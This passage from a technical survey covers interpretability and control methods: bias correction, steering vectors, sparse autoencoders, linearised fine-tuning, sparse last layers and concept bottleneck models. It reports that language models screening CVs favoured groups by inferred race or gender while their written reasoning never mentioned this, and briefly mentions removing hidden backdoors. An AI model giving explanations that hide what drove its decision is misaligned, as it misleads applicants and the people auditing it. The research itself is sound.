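To remove this term, Pfeuffer and colleagues apply Žliobaitė's repair to learned features. They train a network on part of the data, leaving out the attribute. They then freeze its features and use the rest of the data to fit a new last layer that includes a term for the attribute. They swap the two parts, repeat the procedure and average the resulting models. To make a prediction, they average over all values of the attribute in the training data, so a person's own value has no direct effect.

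They tested the method by training a model to recognise heavy drinkers from brain scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They resampled the training scans so that age strongly predicted drinking, and tested the model on scans where age did not.

| Method | AUC on balanced test data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on balanced data | 0.702 |
| Ordinary training | 0.614 |
| Age as an extra input to the whole network | 0.612 |
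| Erasing age with the *LEACE* formula | 0.642 |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced groups | 0.672 |
| Control variable, one split of the data | 0.666 |
| Control variable, average over three splits | 0.686 |

Every model below the first row was trained on the data in which age predicted drinking. Adding age as an input didn't help, because a flexible network can mix the effect of age with that of the scan. The control variable also did much worse, at 0.635, when the network and its new last layer were trained on the same scans.

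The control variable's lead over last-layer retraining seems to come from averaging several networks. With one split, each method used half the scans to train the features, and last-layer retraining scored slightly higher. Last-layer retraining might gain from averaging too. But it needs separate groups, so Pfeuffer and colleagues had to divide age into five bands, and such grouping becomes impractical with many attributes. Last-layer retraining also lowered the AUC from 0.702 to 0.645 on training data where age was already balanced.

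Erasing everything correlated with age can also remove useful information, because ageing changes the brain and some of those changes may affect the outcome that a doctor wants to predict. A control variable can keep this information. A developer concerned with fairness may want it removed, and Pfeuffer and colleagues offer an optional step for this.

The control variable works only if the model can separate the two effects. If ρ is the highest correlation between any function of the input and any function of the attribute, the squared error in the estimated input effect can be up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times the squared error in the fitted outcome. In the district example, ρ is 0.6 and the factor is about 1.6; if ρ were 0.99, it would be about 50. If the attribute is fully visible in the input, like a hospital tag on an X-ray, the model can't separate the effects. The developer also has to measure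 the attribute accurately, because with a noisy measurement part of the bias remains however much data they collect.

### Hiring decisions by language models

Employers who use language models to screen CVs often remove the applicants' names, which resembles deleting the group column. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a setting based on Singapore. The researchers made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymous CVs by changing details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. The 18 language models could infer ethnicity and gender well from these details, and favoured the ones associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models to explain their choices sometimes seemed to increase the bias.

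Another simple approach is to tell the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models pairs of CVs that differed only in what they suggested about race or gender, together with one of four instructions against bias. In a plain test, the instructions kept the difference in interview rates between Black and white applicants below about 2 percentage points for the open-weight models. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the name, location and culture of Meta, the difference rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small, one of the open-weight models. Differences of 6 to 9 points appeared in three leading commercial models of the time.

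These differences favoured Black applicants over white ones, and usually women over men by a smaller margin. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description changed little. When the commercial models had to reason before answering, the racial difference disappeared, but it came back when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Race and gender never came up in the written reasoning, even in the 63 cases where changing only the applicant's apparent race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. A developer therefore could not have relied on a successful test of one prompt, or on the model's explanations, to predict how the model would treat applicants in another setting.

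Karvonen and Marks also edited the models' internal activity. For each layer, they calculated the average activity for Black-associated and white-associated inputs, and took the scaled difference as a direction u of length 1. They did the same for gender. While the model runs, the edit changes its activity v as follows:

v → v − (v · u − m)u

Here m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. After the edit, every input has the same value, m, in that direction, much as if the group's term in a linear model had been replaced with a constant. The choice of constant hardly matters in a linear model, but the later layers of a deep network may not work properly with a value they rarely received in training. Setting the value to zero worked for two of the models but made the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

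With the midpoint, the differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. The researchers had calculated the directions from short invented scenarios, yet the edit worked on real CVs. It also worked when deleting names would not have helped because the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, for example at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory.

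As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 model and 3.7 for the smaller one. In settings without bias, the average share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit requires access to a model's internal activity, so Karvonen and Marks tested it only on the four open-weight models. They also mention that Nguyen and Tan (2025) tried to erase race from two smaller models, but this removed only about half of the bias and generalized poorly to other prompts. A correction that works on one network therefore may not work on another.

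The midpoint edit doesn't depend on which group a model favours, which helps because later audits found that the favoured group varies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 paired job applications each. Every model released since 2024 either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3 points. In the Singapore study, the models favoured Chinese and Caucasian men. A fixed bonus for one group could make the bias worse in a different setting, whereas the midpoint edit moves both groups to the same value. But the developer still has to choose the groups and find a direction that separates them, and Karvonen and Marks tried this only for Black and white applicants and for men and women.

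## Do interpretability and controllability go together?

In a scorecard, a developer can see how the model uses a feature from that feature's weight, and can change the same weight if the model does the wrong thing. Many researchers hope for something similar in deep networks. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, studying a network's internal mechanisms can provide both a richer understanding of the network and "more reliable control".

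Interpretability and controllability don't always go together. Researchers have found cases where people understood part of a model but still couldn't correct it, and others where people controlled a model without knowing how it works.

### Seeing the weights of a linear model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people use a linear model better when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

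The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Some participants saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw a model with eight. Half of the people who saw each model could also see its weights, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same predictions, with one exception, and showed everyone the same eight facts about each apartment. Almost the only difference between the groups was therefore how the researchers presented the model.

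After practicing on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The table shows the average results for the ten typical apartments.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
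| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People who saw the two weights could predict the model best, so that model was the most simulatable in Lipton's terms. Seeing eight weights did not help people predict the model. But being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely, even though copying its predictions would have made them more accurate.

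The last two apartments were unusual, and the models priced them far too high. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, and one of these apartments had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. The two groups who saw the weights valued it at $1.48 million and $1.38 million on average, while the two groups who didn't see them valued it at $1.36 million and $1.25 million. Seeing the weights kept people's estimates roughly a tenth higher, closer to the model's mistaken price. On the other unusual apartment, people who saw the weights were again less accurate, and people without any model were the most accurate.

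A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave much the same results. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. The researchers suspected that people who saw many numbers had overlooked the odd apartments, so in the fourth experiment they warned half of the 800 participants that certain apartments might be outliers. Participants who got no warning valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million with visible weights and $1.32 million with hidden ones. Those who were warned valued it at $1.27 million in both cases.

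The visible weights did help the researchers, who could see at once that the models overvalued extra bathrooms and used this to design some of the test cases. A list of weights may be useful for finding faults in a model even if it distracts someone who is using the model to price an apartment.

The participants also couldn't repair the model, only override its predictions one at a time. People in the EluciDebug study could change the weights they saw, but they got explanations and editing tools together, so that study can't show how much the explanations alone helped. Both studies tested people without special training, and data scientists might do better.

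### Detecting a concept and steering by it

The activity inside a deep network doesn't come with labelled weights, so researchers use other tools to read it. A probe is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, trained to detect a concept from the activity h of one layer. If the probe is accurate, the layer contains information about the concept. Researchers can also try to steer the network by adding a multiple of the probe's weights, αw, to h, but this may not work even if the probe is accurate.

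A probe needs labelled examples of its concept. A sparse autoencoder, like the one in the CLIP study, learns its components without labels. Its training minimizes:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|aⱼ|

The first term rewards an accurate copy ĥ of the activity, and the second keeps most of the component strengths aⱼ at zero for any given input. People or language models then label each component based on the texts that activate it.

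Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared how well such methods detect concepts and how well they steer. They used 500 concepts and two versions of Gemma-2, an open-weight language model. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained it. To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to bring the concept into its answers. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score was:

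score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that failed completely on any of the three got a score of zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, best variant | not tested | 0.741 |
| One direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder component, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
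| Autoencoder component, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is the average activity for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. It detected concepts about as well as the probe, but its steering score was more than twice as high. Choosing autoencoder components by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

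A small example shows how a perfect probe can be useless for steering. Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers:

h₁ = s + n, h₂ = n

Here s is 1 if the text mentions dogs and 0 if it does not, and n is something unrelated that varies from text to text. A probe with the direction (1, −1) recovers s exactly, because h₁ − h₂ = s. Suppose the later layers add the two numbers together. Steering with the probe's direction raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1, so the output stays the same. Adding the difference in means, which is (1, 0), raises the output by 1.

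The later layers may therefore not respond to the direction that is best for reading a concept, so the developer has to test separately whether they do.

Detection and steering can go together better when a method is trained for both. One method in the table, from Wu and colleagues, did reasonably well at both tasks. They trained a single direction to detect the concept and to make the model produce it. Its steering score was close to prompting's on the smaller model but well behind on the larger one.

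### Steering and prompting

Prompting ranked first for steering, even though it requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) got a similar result in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They tried to make four language models mention ten simple topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco, in reply to 210 open-ended prompts. They counted an edit as successful if the word appeared in the next 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and also measured whether the text remained coherent.

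The probes detected every topic with 100% accuracy, on both training and test data. But probes and autoencoders needed much larger edits than some other methods to bring the topic into the text. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes had often learned spurious features of their training sentences. The autoencoders had unreliable labels. For example, one component labelled "references to coffee" sometimes responded to beans, and strengthening it only sometimes made the model mention coffee.

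The best internal method was the logit lens, which applies the network's own output layer to the activity of an earlier layer to show which words that activity favours. The researchers found a way to reverse this process, so that they could raise a word's score and convert the result back into activity. The logit lens and a variant with an extra trained step succeeded in about 50 to 60% of cases while the text stayed close to its usual coherence. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence. When the edits were too strong, every method made the text repetitive.

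Prompting also usually worked best on harder targets, including religious language, gendered language and answers in French, but a user can easily ask for all of these. Instructions against bias worked less well in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. The bias returned once the prompts became realistic, and editing the model's internal activity removed most of it. Prompting works well for adding a subject to a text, but these comparisons don't show that it works equally well for removing an unwanted influence from a decision.

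### Locating a fact and editing it

A developer who wants to correct a false fact in a language model might first look for where the model stores it. One common method is activation patching. The developer runs the model on two inputs, copies the activity of one layer from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, that layer carries information that affects the answer, and the developer might then try editing it.

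Bhalla and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues (2023) among the researchers who have found that patching is seriously limited as a guide to model editing. Patching identifies activity that matters for the present answer, which is a different task from finding a set of weights that can produce a new one.

Knowing which weight in a network produced an output does not always tell a developer which one to edit. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a first weight of 3 and then by a second weight of 1, so an input of 1 becomes 3. The tripling comes entirely from the first weight, but a developer who wants an output of 6 can double either one. The choice depends on side effects. If other inputs pass only through the second weight, changing it will alter their outputs too.

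General research on how networks store facts has still helped with editing, even if tracing one particular fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. Orgad and colleagues point to work that described certain layers of language models as a kind of lookup table, where a pattern in the input retrieves stored information. This description inspired several editing methods that change those layers.

### Comparing 90 autoencoders

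Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders to test whether those with the clearest components are also the best for steering. The autoencoders covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 active components at a time to about 820.

To measure interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each component from examples and then used it to predict which new texts would activate the component. The score was the share of correct predictions. For steering, the researchers used the same score as Wu and colleagues. They then compared the autoencoders in pairs with Kendall's rank correlation, which, leaving ties aside, is:

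τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Interpretability therefore predicted control somewhat, but a developer who relied on it would often choose the worse autoencoder for steering. The link was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, where τ was 0.54, and slightly negative among those with 520 or more active components, though these groups were too small for firm conclusions.

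Wang and colleagues also found a better way to choose components for steering. They strengthened each component in turn, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words, and kept groups of components with large effects. The method doesn't require knowing what a component means.

| Language model | All components | Best earlier selection method | Selection by change in confidence |
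|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Selection more than doubled the steering score of every model. The researchers tried several groups of components and kept the one that steered best, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

They report that the link with interpretability vanishes for the most effective components, but their evidence is indirect. The near-zero correlation (−0.069) is between an autoencoder's interpretability and its percentage improvement from selection. An autoencoder that already steers well has less room to improve in percentage terms, so the more interpretable autoencoders could still have had higher final scores.

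### Information that a network does not use

A network may also contain information that it has not learned to use. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, through eight stages of training. The models chose between answers in four kinds of simple task. At every stage, Xun trained probes to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity, then tried to steer the model towards that answer by adding the probe's direction to the activity.

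The probes worked almost perfectly from step 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run, with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every model. The models' own answers were much worse. The largest model started close to chance, at 0.52, and reached 0.91 only at the end. For most of its training, an observer could have read the right answer from the model's activity even though the model often failed to give it.

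Steering rarely helped. Xun compared each edit with random edits of the same size, for each of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. In 43 of them, steering had no detectable effect. In four, all within the first 2,000 training steps, it pushed the models away from the correct answer. It helped in only one, the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of 48 comparisons would cross Xun's threshold by chance, so a single success is weak evidence that steering worked.

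According to the paper's subtitle, internal representations become readable before they become causal. The experiment supports the first part better than the second, since the probe directions never became reliably useful for steering. It also tested only a simple kind of steering, at one layer. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was greater than any effect Xun found in the study, so small improvements could have gone unnoticed. A repeat with two models from another family, OLMo-2, gave weaker evidence for the same pattern.

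### Predicting where steering will work

These failures don't mean that a developer can learn nothing about control by looking inside a network. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a measure that predicts the success of steering quite well. It is based on the logit lens:

A = share of prompts for which the output layer, applied to this layer's activity, picks the correct next word

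A trained probe shows whether a concept is present in some form, while a high value of A means that the network's own output layer can already read it. Billa compared A with the effect of difference-in-means steering for 24 concepts in five language models. Across concepts, the rank correlation between the highest A at any layer and the strongest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. For continents, A reached about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target word by up to 77 percentage points. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, A stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than one point.

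Billa distinguishes three cases. If even a small trained network can't extract the concept from a layer, no steering method will work there. If the trained network can extract it but the output layer can't, simple steering fails, though more complex methods might succeed. If the output layer can extract it, simple steering works. Gemma-2-2B, for instance, had information about sequences such as the days of the week by layer 5 of 26, but its output layer couldn't extract it until around layer 18.

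This helps to explain the earlier results. Simple steering works when the output layer U responds to a direction d in roughly the same way as a linear model would:

U(h + d) ≈ U(h) + U(d)

A developer can then calculate U(d) beforehand to see which words will become more likely. This also fits the logit lens's success in the study by Bhalla and colleagues. The ordinary probes in the other studies didn't test whether the output layer could read the same information.

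The measure also helps to limit side effects. For all five groups of prompts that Billa tested, steering at the recommended layer affected the target more, relative to how much it disturbed unrelated prompts, than steering at the middle layer, a common choice. Scores from a model with 1.5 billion weights also predicted steering in an 8-billion-weight model, with a correlation of 0.85, so developers could screen concepts on the smaller model with less computation.

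But Billa got these results with single-word answers and carefully matched concepts. In an earlier comparison of less similar tasks, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The measure has not yet been shown to predict control over traits such as honesty, which affect whole conversations.

### What successful control proves

The vector in the earlier example makes a model more polite, but this doesn't prove that the model has its own variable for politeness. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) supports this argument by distinguishing three levels of evidence, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The table applies these levels to a model that refuses dangerous requests.

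| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Some internal activity predicts refusal | People can read refusal from this layer | Whether the model uses this activity to decide |
| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change works under the tested conditions | Whether this is the model's own mechanism, and whether the change will work on new attacks |
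| On one particular prompt, a certain change would have caused refusal | A claim about that one run | What would happen on other prompts |

For example, suppose a model refuses a request whenever d + t is greater than 1, where d measures how dangerous the request seems and t measures how apologetic the model's tone is. Adding 2 to t makes the model refuse everything, so t is a reliable control. But in ordinary use t is always 0 and all refusals come from d, so monitoring t would not predict them and deleting t would not prevent them.

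Different directions can also have the same effect. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoder edits were nearly at right angles to logit-lens edits, even for topics where both methods succeeded. If each success proved that the method had found the model's own representation of a topic such as yoga, the model would need several unrelated representations of it.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about labels. The label on an autoencoder component is evidence of the first kind, because it predicts when the component will be active. They cite research in which automated labelling gave high scores even to random structures. A clear label therefore doesn't show that the component affects the output, or that it is the only component for the concept.

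A developer who only wants fewer dangerous answers may not care how an edit works and can judge it by its results. The mechanism matters when conditions change. An edit that acts on the model's usual mechanism is more likely to work on an unfamiliar attack than one that acts through a route the model doesn't normally use, where test results are the only evidence that the edit works. Joshi and colleagues report that interventions that look effective on benchmarks often fail when the inputs change.

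### Cases where understanding led to action

Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible, and they list cases where it has already led to useful decisions. In some cases, researchers used their knowledge of how models represent concepts to disturb those representations during training, which removed hidden backdoors and made the models more robust. Research on how transformers continue patterns from earlier in a text also influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model that needed the same ability.

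Understanding a model can also help people without changing the model. Orgad and colleagues mention methods that use a model's internal activity to detect likely errors, so that users know when to check an answer or pass the question to another system. A probe can be valuable for this even if its direction is useless for steering. Researchers have also found chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters.

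Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are a small part of the field. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for offering too little that people could act on. Many studies also compare interpretability methods only with each other. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare them with prompting and fine-tuning, repeat the tests on other models, and check that an edit leaves unrelated abilities intact. They concede that for many lines of research, nobody has yet shown that interpretability methods outperform the simpler alternatives.

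## Can a deep network be made as controllable as a linear model?

Steering and editing methods usually involve finding something to adjust in a network that is already trained. A developer can also train a network so that one part is linear, then apply the formulas for linear models to that part. The linear part can be the network's response to its weights, its last layer, or a layer of named concepts just before the output.

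### A network that is linear in its weights

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained network with weights w₀ until it has the weights w. Let F(s) be the output for an input x when the weights are a fraction s of the way from w₀ to w. If the network is smooth, then for some s* between 0 and 1:

F(1) = F(0) + F′(0) + ½F″(s*)

By the chain rule, F′(0) is the gradient at the pretrained weights times the change in weights. The last term grows roughly with the square of that change, so it is small if fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly. Dropping it leaves the linearised network:

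f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀) · (w − w₀)

The first-order approximation of a network around the weights w₀ is a linear model. Its features are the slopes ∇f(x, w₀), one for each weight in the network, and its weights are the changes w − w₀. The slopes depend on x in a complicated way, so the model can still classify photographs, but they do not depend on w.

Let G be a table with one row of slopes for each training example, f₀ the pretrained network's outputs, and y the labels. With the squared error and a penalty λ‖w − w₀‖², training has a single solution:

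w − w₀ = (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹Gᵀ(y − f₀)

If the developer changes the label yᵢ by dy, the weights change by exactly (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹gᵢ dy, where gᵢ lists the slopes for example i. This is the least-squares formula with slopes in place of features.

In *LQF*, Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020) turned this into a practical way to train image classifiers. Earlier linearised networks were only slightly more accurate than a linear classifier trained on the pretrained network's features. The researchers replaced cross-entropy with squared error, adjusted the training steps to the curvature of the loss, and used hidden units that output a small fraction of any negative input. The table shows test errors for eight of their ten tasks. All the methods started from networks pretrained on ImageNet.

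| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | LQF | Linear classifier on fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 14.1% | 14.5% | 15.7% |
| Indoor scenes | 20.5% | 20.7% | 24.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.6% | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| Dog breeds | 13.8% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| Flowers | 7.1% | 7.1% | 13.6% |
| Bird species | 19.6% | 24.0% | 29.2% |
| Aircraft models | 14.5% | 34.5% | 54.2% |
| Car models | 9.6% | 27.1% | 47.3% |

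Across all ten tasks, LQF's error was a median of 12% higher than ordinary fine-tuning's, compared with 71% higher for the linear classifier. The gap between LQF and fine-tuning was much larger on aircraft and cars, which differ most from the pretraining data. Combining the network's final features differently reduced LQF's error on cars to 16.3%, still well above fine-tuning's 9.6%.

LQF usually did better than ordinary fine-tuning when there were only a few examples per class. When data arrived in batches and Achille and colleagues continued training from the old weights after each one, LQF stayed close to the accuracy of a network retrained from scratch on all the data, while ordinary fine-tuning fell behind.

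The formula gives the exact effect of a single training example in theory, but the matrix GᵀG has a row for each of the network's millions of weights, so the researchers had to approximate its inverse. They tested the estimates indirectly, by ranking training images by their estimated effect on other predictions. Accuracy fell faster when they removed the images with the largest estimated effects. This supports the ranking, but it is weaker evidence that each estimate was the right size. The formula also applies only to the linearised network, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to use that network and accept its errors.

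### Why a linearised network cannot learn new features

The slopes come from the pretrained weights and never change. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, ux − 1), and pretraining has set u to 0.5. The unit outputs 0.5 for x = 3 and 0 for x = 1. Fine-tuning then raises u to 2:

| Input | Before | After, real unit | After, linearised unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

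The real unit has started to respond to x = 1. The linearised unit can't, because its slope for that input was zero at the start and stays fixed. LQF lets through a fraction of negative values, which gives the unit a small slope there, but that slope is fixed too.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning a small network from pretrained weights can produce a feature that training from random weights would not. A linearised analysis cannot capture this feature learning, and according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), this is why linearised models often overestimate how much data a network needs. LQF's errors on aircraft and cars fit this explanation, since telling similar aircraft or car models apart may require details that the pretrained network had not learned to detect.

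A developer can instead keep an ordinary network close to its linear approximation. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) does this by penalising the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. The paper tests the penalty on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. It measures the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of its linear approximation.

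| Task | Penalty strength | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| Grammaticality | 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| Grammaticality | 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| Review sentiment | 0 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| Review sentiment | 0.1 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| Review sentiment | 10 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| Review sentiment | 50 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty strength of 10 reduced accuracy almost not at all, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap on the first task and a sixth on the second. Weak penalties widened the gap on the sentiment task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is not automatically linear but that developers can make it more so. In these tests, fine-tuning could not be made much more linear without losing accuracy.

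### A last layer that people can read

Most deep networks already end in a linear layer, which is why retraining that layer can correct some biases. But it may have too many weights for anyone to inspect. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a standard network adds up 2,048 learned features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features and fitted a new last layer with weights β by minimizing:

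loss + λ[½(1 − α)‖β‖² + α Σ|βⱼ|]

The last term sets most weights to exactly zero. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to come close to the original accuracy. The table also shows the results when each model was limited to its highest-weighted features, ten per class for photographs and five for text.

| Task | Original layer | Sparse layer | Original, top features only | Sparse, top features only |
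|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| Review sentiment | 91.5% | 90.4% | 53.1% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 82.5% | 55.4% | 82.3% |
| Insulting comments | 72.7% | 77.1% | 50.0% | 75.8% |

On the text tasks, the model did little better than guessing when it used only the top five features of the original layer. A developer who looked only at that layer's largest weights would have learned almost nothing about how the model reached its answers. With the sparse layer, the top five features accounted for nearly all of the model's accuracy.

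Wong and colleagues tested whether the sparse layer helps people predict the model. They showed online workers five features that the network used for an unnamed class, along with the features' weights, and asked which of three photographs the network would rate highest for that class. The workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original one, compared with 33% for guessing. The features had to be recognisable in pictures, and the pictures shown in the paper come from networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. Those networks were only 61% accurate on ImageNet, so making features recognisable can reduce accuracy much more than the sparse layer does.

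The sparse layer also revealed a failed bias correction. Developers had retrained a BERT model to stop it from treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of a toxic comment. Word clouds for the retrained model's features showed that it now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse model's prediction to non-toxic 74% of the time. With the original last layer, this happened 62% of the time, but the fault was harder to see.

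The most direct result on control is that setting one feature to zero in a misclassified photograph corrected more than 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet. The developer can calculate the change beforehand, because removing feature j lowers each class's score by βⱼhⱼ, where βⱼ is that class's weight for the feature and hⱼ is the feature's value. Each correction applies to only one photograph, whereas setting the weight itself to zero would also change the scores of other photographs with that feature.

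### Language models that edit the last layer

A developer can now ask a language model to make such edits. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) gave five language models tools for reading, changing and testing the weights of image classifiers. A typical request was to move one bird species to another class. Each model received the network's responses to five or eight images whose classification should change and 64 whose classification should not. It could make up to eight edits and 20 test runs but could not train the network.

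The two main editors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could change any layer. Astra changed the last layer's weights in 291 of 292 attempts and Opus in 296 of 308. Opus's edits usually had a simple form. If d is a direction that separates the images to be moved from the others, the edit adds βd to the weights of the new class and subtracts it from those of the old one, where β is the size of the edit. For an image with features h, the scores change by:

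new class: +β(d · h)  old class: −β(d · h)

If β is 0.5 and d · h is 2, the new class's score rises by 1 and the old class's score falls by 1. An image with d · h = 0 is unaffected. Side effects therefore depend on whether the earlier layers give other images a component along d.

Ropinski and Kranz developed a training method that takes this into account. During training, it simulates such an edit, checks the result on images not used to define the edit, adjusts the whole network so that the edit would work better, and then discards the simulated edit. An older method does the same but simulates gradient steps instead. The table gives the share of intended changes that succeeded minus the share of other predictions that changed or became wrong, averaged over nine combinations of network and task.

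| Training method | Edited by GPT-6 Astra | Edited by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Rehearsing gradient steps | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Rehearsing direct edits | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The difference between the two rehearsal methods is not statistically significant. Preparation helped most where standard networks were hard to edit. In one bird task, it raised Opus's score from 0.33 to 0.76. In four of the nine combinations, it made little difference on average. The edits still reduced overall accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points with every training method.

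Ropinski and Kranz also included a sparse last layer when they first compared ten training methods using scripted edits. It was not among the strongest methods, so a layer that is easier to interpret is not necessarily easier to edit.

### Named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a deep network first scores concepts that people have named, and a linear layer then computes the answer from those scores:

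z = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b

A bird classifier might score "webbed feet" and "hooked bill" before it decides whether a photograph shows a waterbird. If it gives webbed feet a score of 0.1 and a user corrects this to 1, the waterbird score rises by 0.9 times the weight on webbed feet. The user can control the result as in a linear model, without measuring the features by hand. But someone must label the concepts in the training data, and the model loses accuracy if an important concept is left out.

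Training for accuracy can still put the missing information into the concept scores, an effect researchers call leakage. Suppose the classifier scores webbed feet at 0.90 when the background is land and 0.92 when it is water. With a weight of 100, that difference adds 2 points to the waterbird score. A user who corrects 0.92 to 1, expecting little change, adds 8 points and also removes the information about the background.

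*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats leakage as harmful to interpretability and control. One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the last layer, which leaves less room for hidden information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage need not prevent control. Several designs that allow leakage respond to users' corrections at least as well as models with very little of it. Some of these designs represent each concept by a list of numbers, and a correction replaces one list with another without erasing the extra information.

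Correcting named concepts works only if the information about each one stays in its own part of the representation. Even then, the user doesn't know what else the model uses. That may be acceptable for identifying birds, but a lender could correct every named concept and still have a model that penalises applicants for where they live.

### Steerling

Guide Labs built a language model on this principle, Steerling-8B, and describes it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model has about 8 billion weights and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its makers first built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and used it to label the training text. Just before the output layer, the model splits its internal activity into three parts:

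h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts that the model learned without names, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next word y, with output weights W_y, splits the same way:

score of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

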